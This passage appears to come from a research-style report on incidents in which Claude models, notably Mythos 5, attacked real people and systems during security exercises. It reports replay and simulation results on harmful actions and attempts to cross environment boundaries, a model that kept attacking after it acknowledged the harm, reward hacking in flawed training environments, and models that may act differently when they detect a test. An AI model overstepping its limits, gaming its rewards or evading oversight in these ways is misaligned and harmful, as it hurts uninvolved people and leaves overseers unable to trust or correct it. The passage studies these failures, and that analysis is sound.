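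The timing of a warning also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the researchers had inserted it three turns earlier. Timing also made a difference in the replays of the AISI incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an early warning about harm to real people reduced the chance of Mythos 5 beginning its attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, explicit evidence that the people were real raised the rate at which it stopped only from 2% to 5%.

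These experiments are limited because each replay begins with a history of earlier actions, and a model may continue a pattern it would not have started by itself.

### The same situation in a simulation

Anthropic therefore built new scenarios that models could play from the beginning. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted area, on a simulated internet. In another, models could not finish ordinary technical work, such as software engineering, without testing or breaking the boundary of their environment. These are the percentages of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in the first scenario, and tried to cross the boundary in the second:

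| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, but their rates of severely harmful action were no lower than those of several older models. The first column therefore shows one very bad result more than steady progress.

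The exact percentages are of little use outside this test, because an automated examiner was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often comparable conditions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also said that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. That was true in this test but not in the original incidents.

### Whether simulated training was to blame

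Anthropic hypothesises that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is close to the general claim about narrow training. In a simulation where nobody can get hurt, an agent that would finish the task regardless of harm earns the same reward as one that would stop to avoid it. If the habit of finishing regardless of harm carried over to real systems, the incidents would resemble goal misgeneralisation. They would not be a pure case, because an explicit statement that the systems were real made Mythos 5 abandon its original route.

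In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes during training, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable.

Other evidence weakens the link. The behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, whereas rewarding it would be expected to make it more common. In the group of tasks Anthropic examined most closely, the behaviour was also more common late in Opus 5's training (0.21%) than late in Mythos 5's (0.14%), yet Opus 5 did far less harm in the simulated exercise. Anthropic found no single root cause.

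Anthropic got a clearer result from an experiment on the training itself. Some of its training environments make a task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Researchers later took a version of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of such alignment environments. On a 1 to 10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more alignment environments about 2.8.

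Both later versions came from the same midway model, so this comparison is much better evidence about training than the incidents are. It suggests that well-chosen training environments can reduce the problem. But the added environments taught the model to accept failure, so the experiment does not show that variety alone would have helped. The scores also come from simulated scenarios, and less biased reasoning does not guarantee safer actions on the real internet.

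### Other explanations

The false statement in the instructions is an obvious alternative explanation. A model told it has no internet access has some reason to suspect that any internet it finds is artificial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this may have contributed, and advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that access is impossible. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. When researchers gave the internal research model a working way to end its task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay, soon after its target had gone offline.

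The false statement cannot explain every failure, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still described real people as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the notes from which the model resumed its work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real, uninvolved person. Once the notes contained about four, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it continued in every replay, even with all 16.

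Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. That would be a failure to generalise, but a different kind from losing skill in an unfamiliar environment. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about the training. They also warn that some newer models may behave better in such tests because they detect that they are being tested.

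Flawed rewards may also have caused the incidents. In April 2026 Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its reinforcement learning environments, including tasks that a model could win by cheating. Its researchers later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's models, this model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce such behaviour even when a model trains on a wide range of environments, but the experiment does not show that it caused the incidents.

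Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests. Monitoring could have stopped the harm, whatever made the models act as they did.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate the Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

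The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, investigators could check whether models trained on a larger share of simulated tasks more readily treat real systems as fake.
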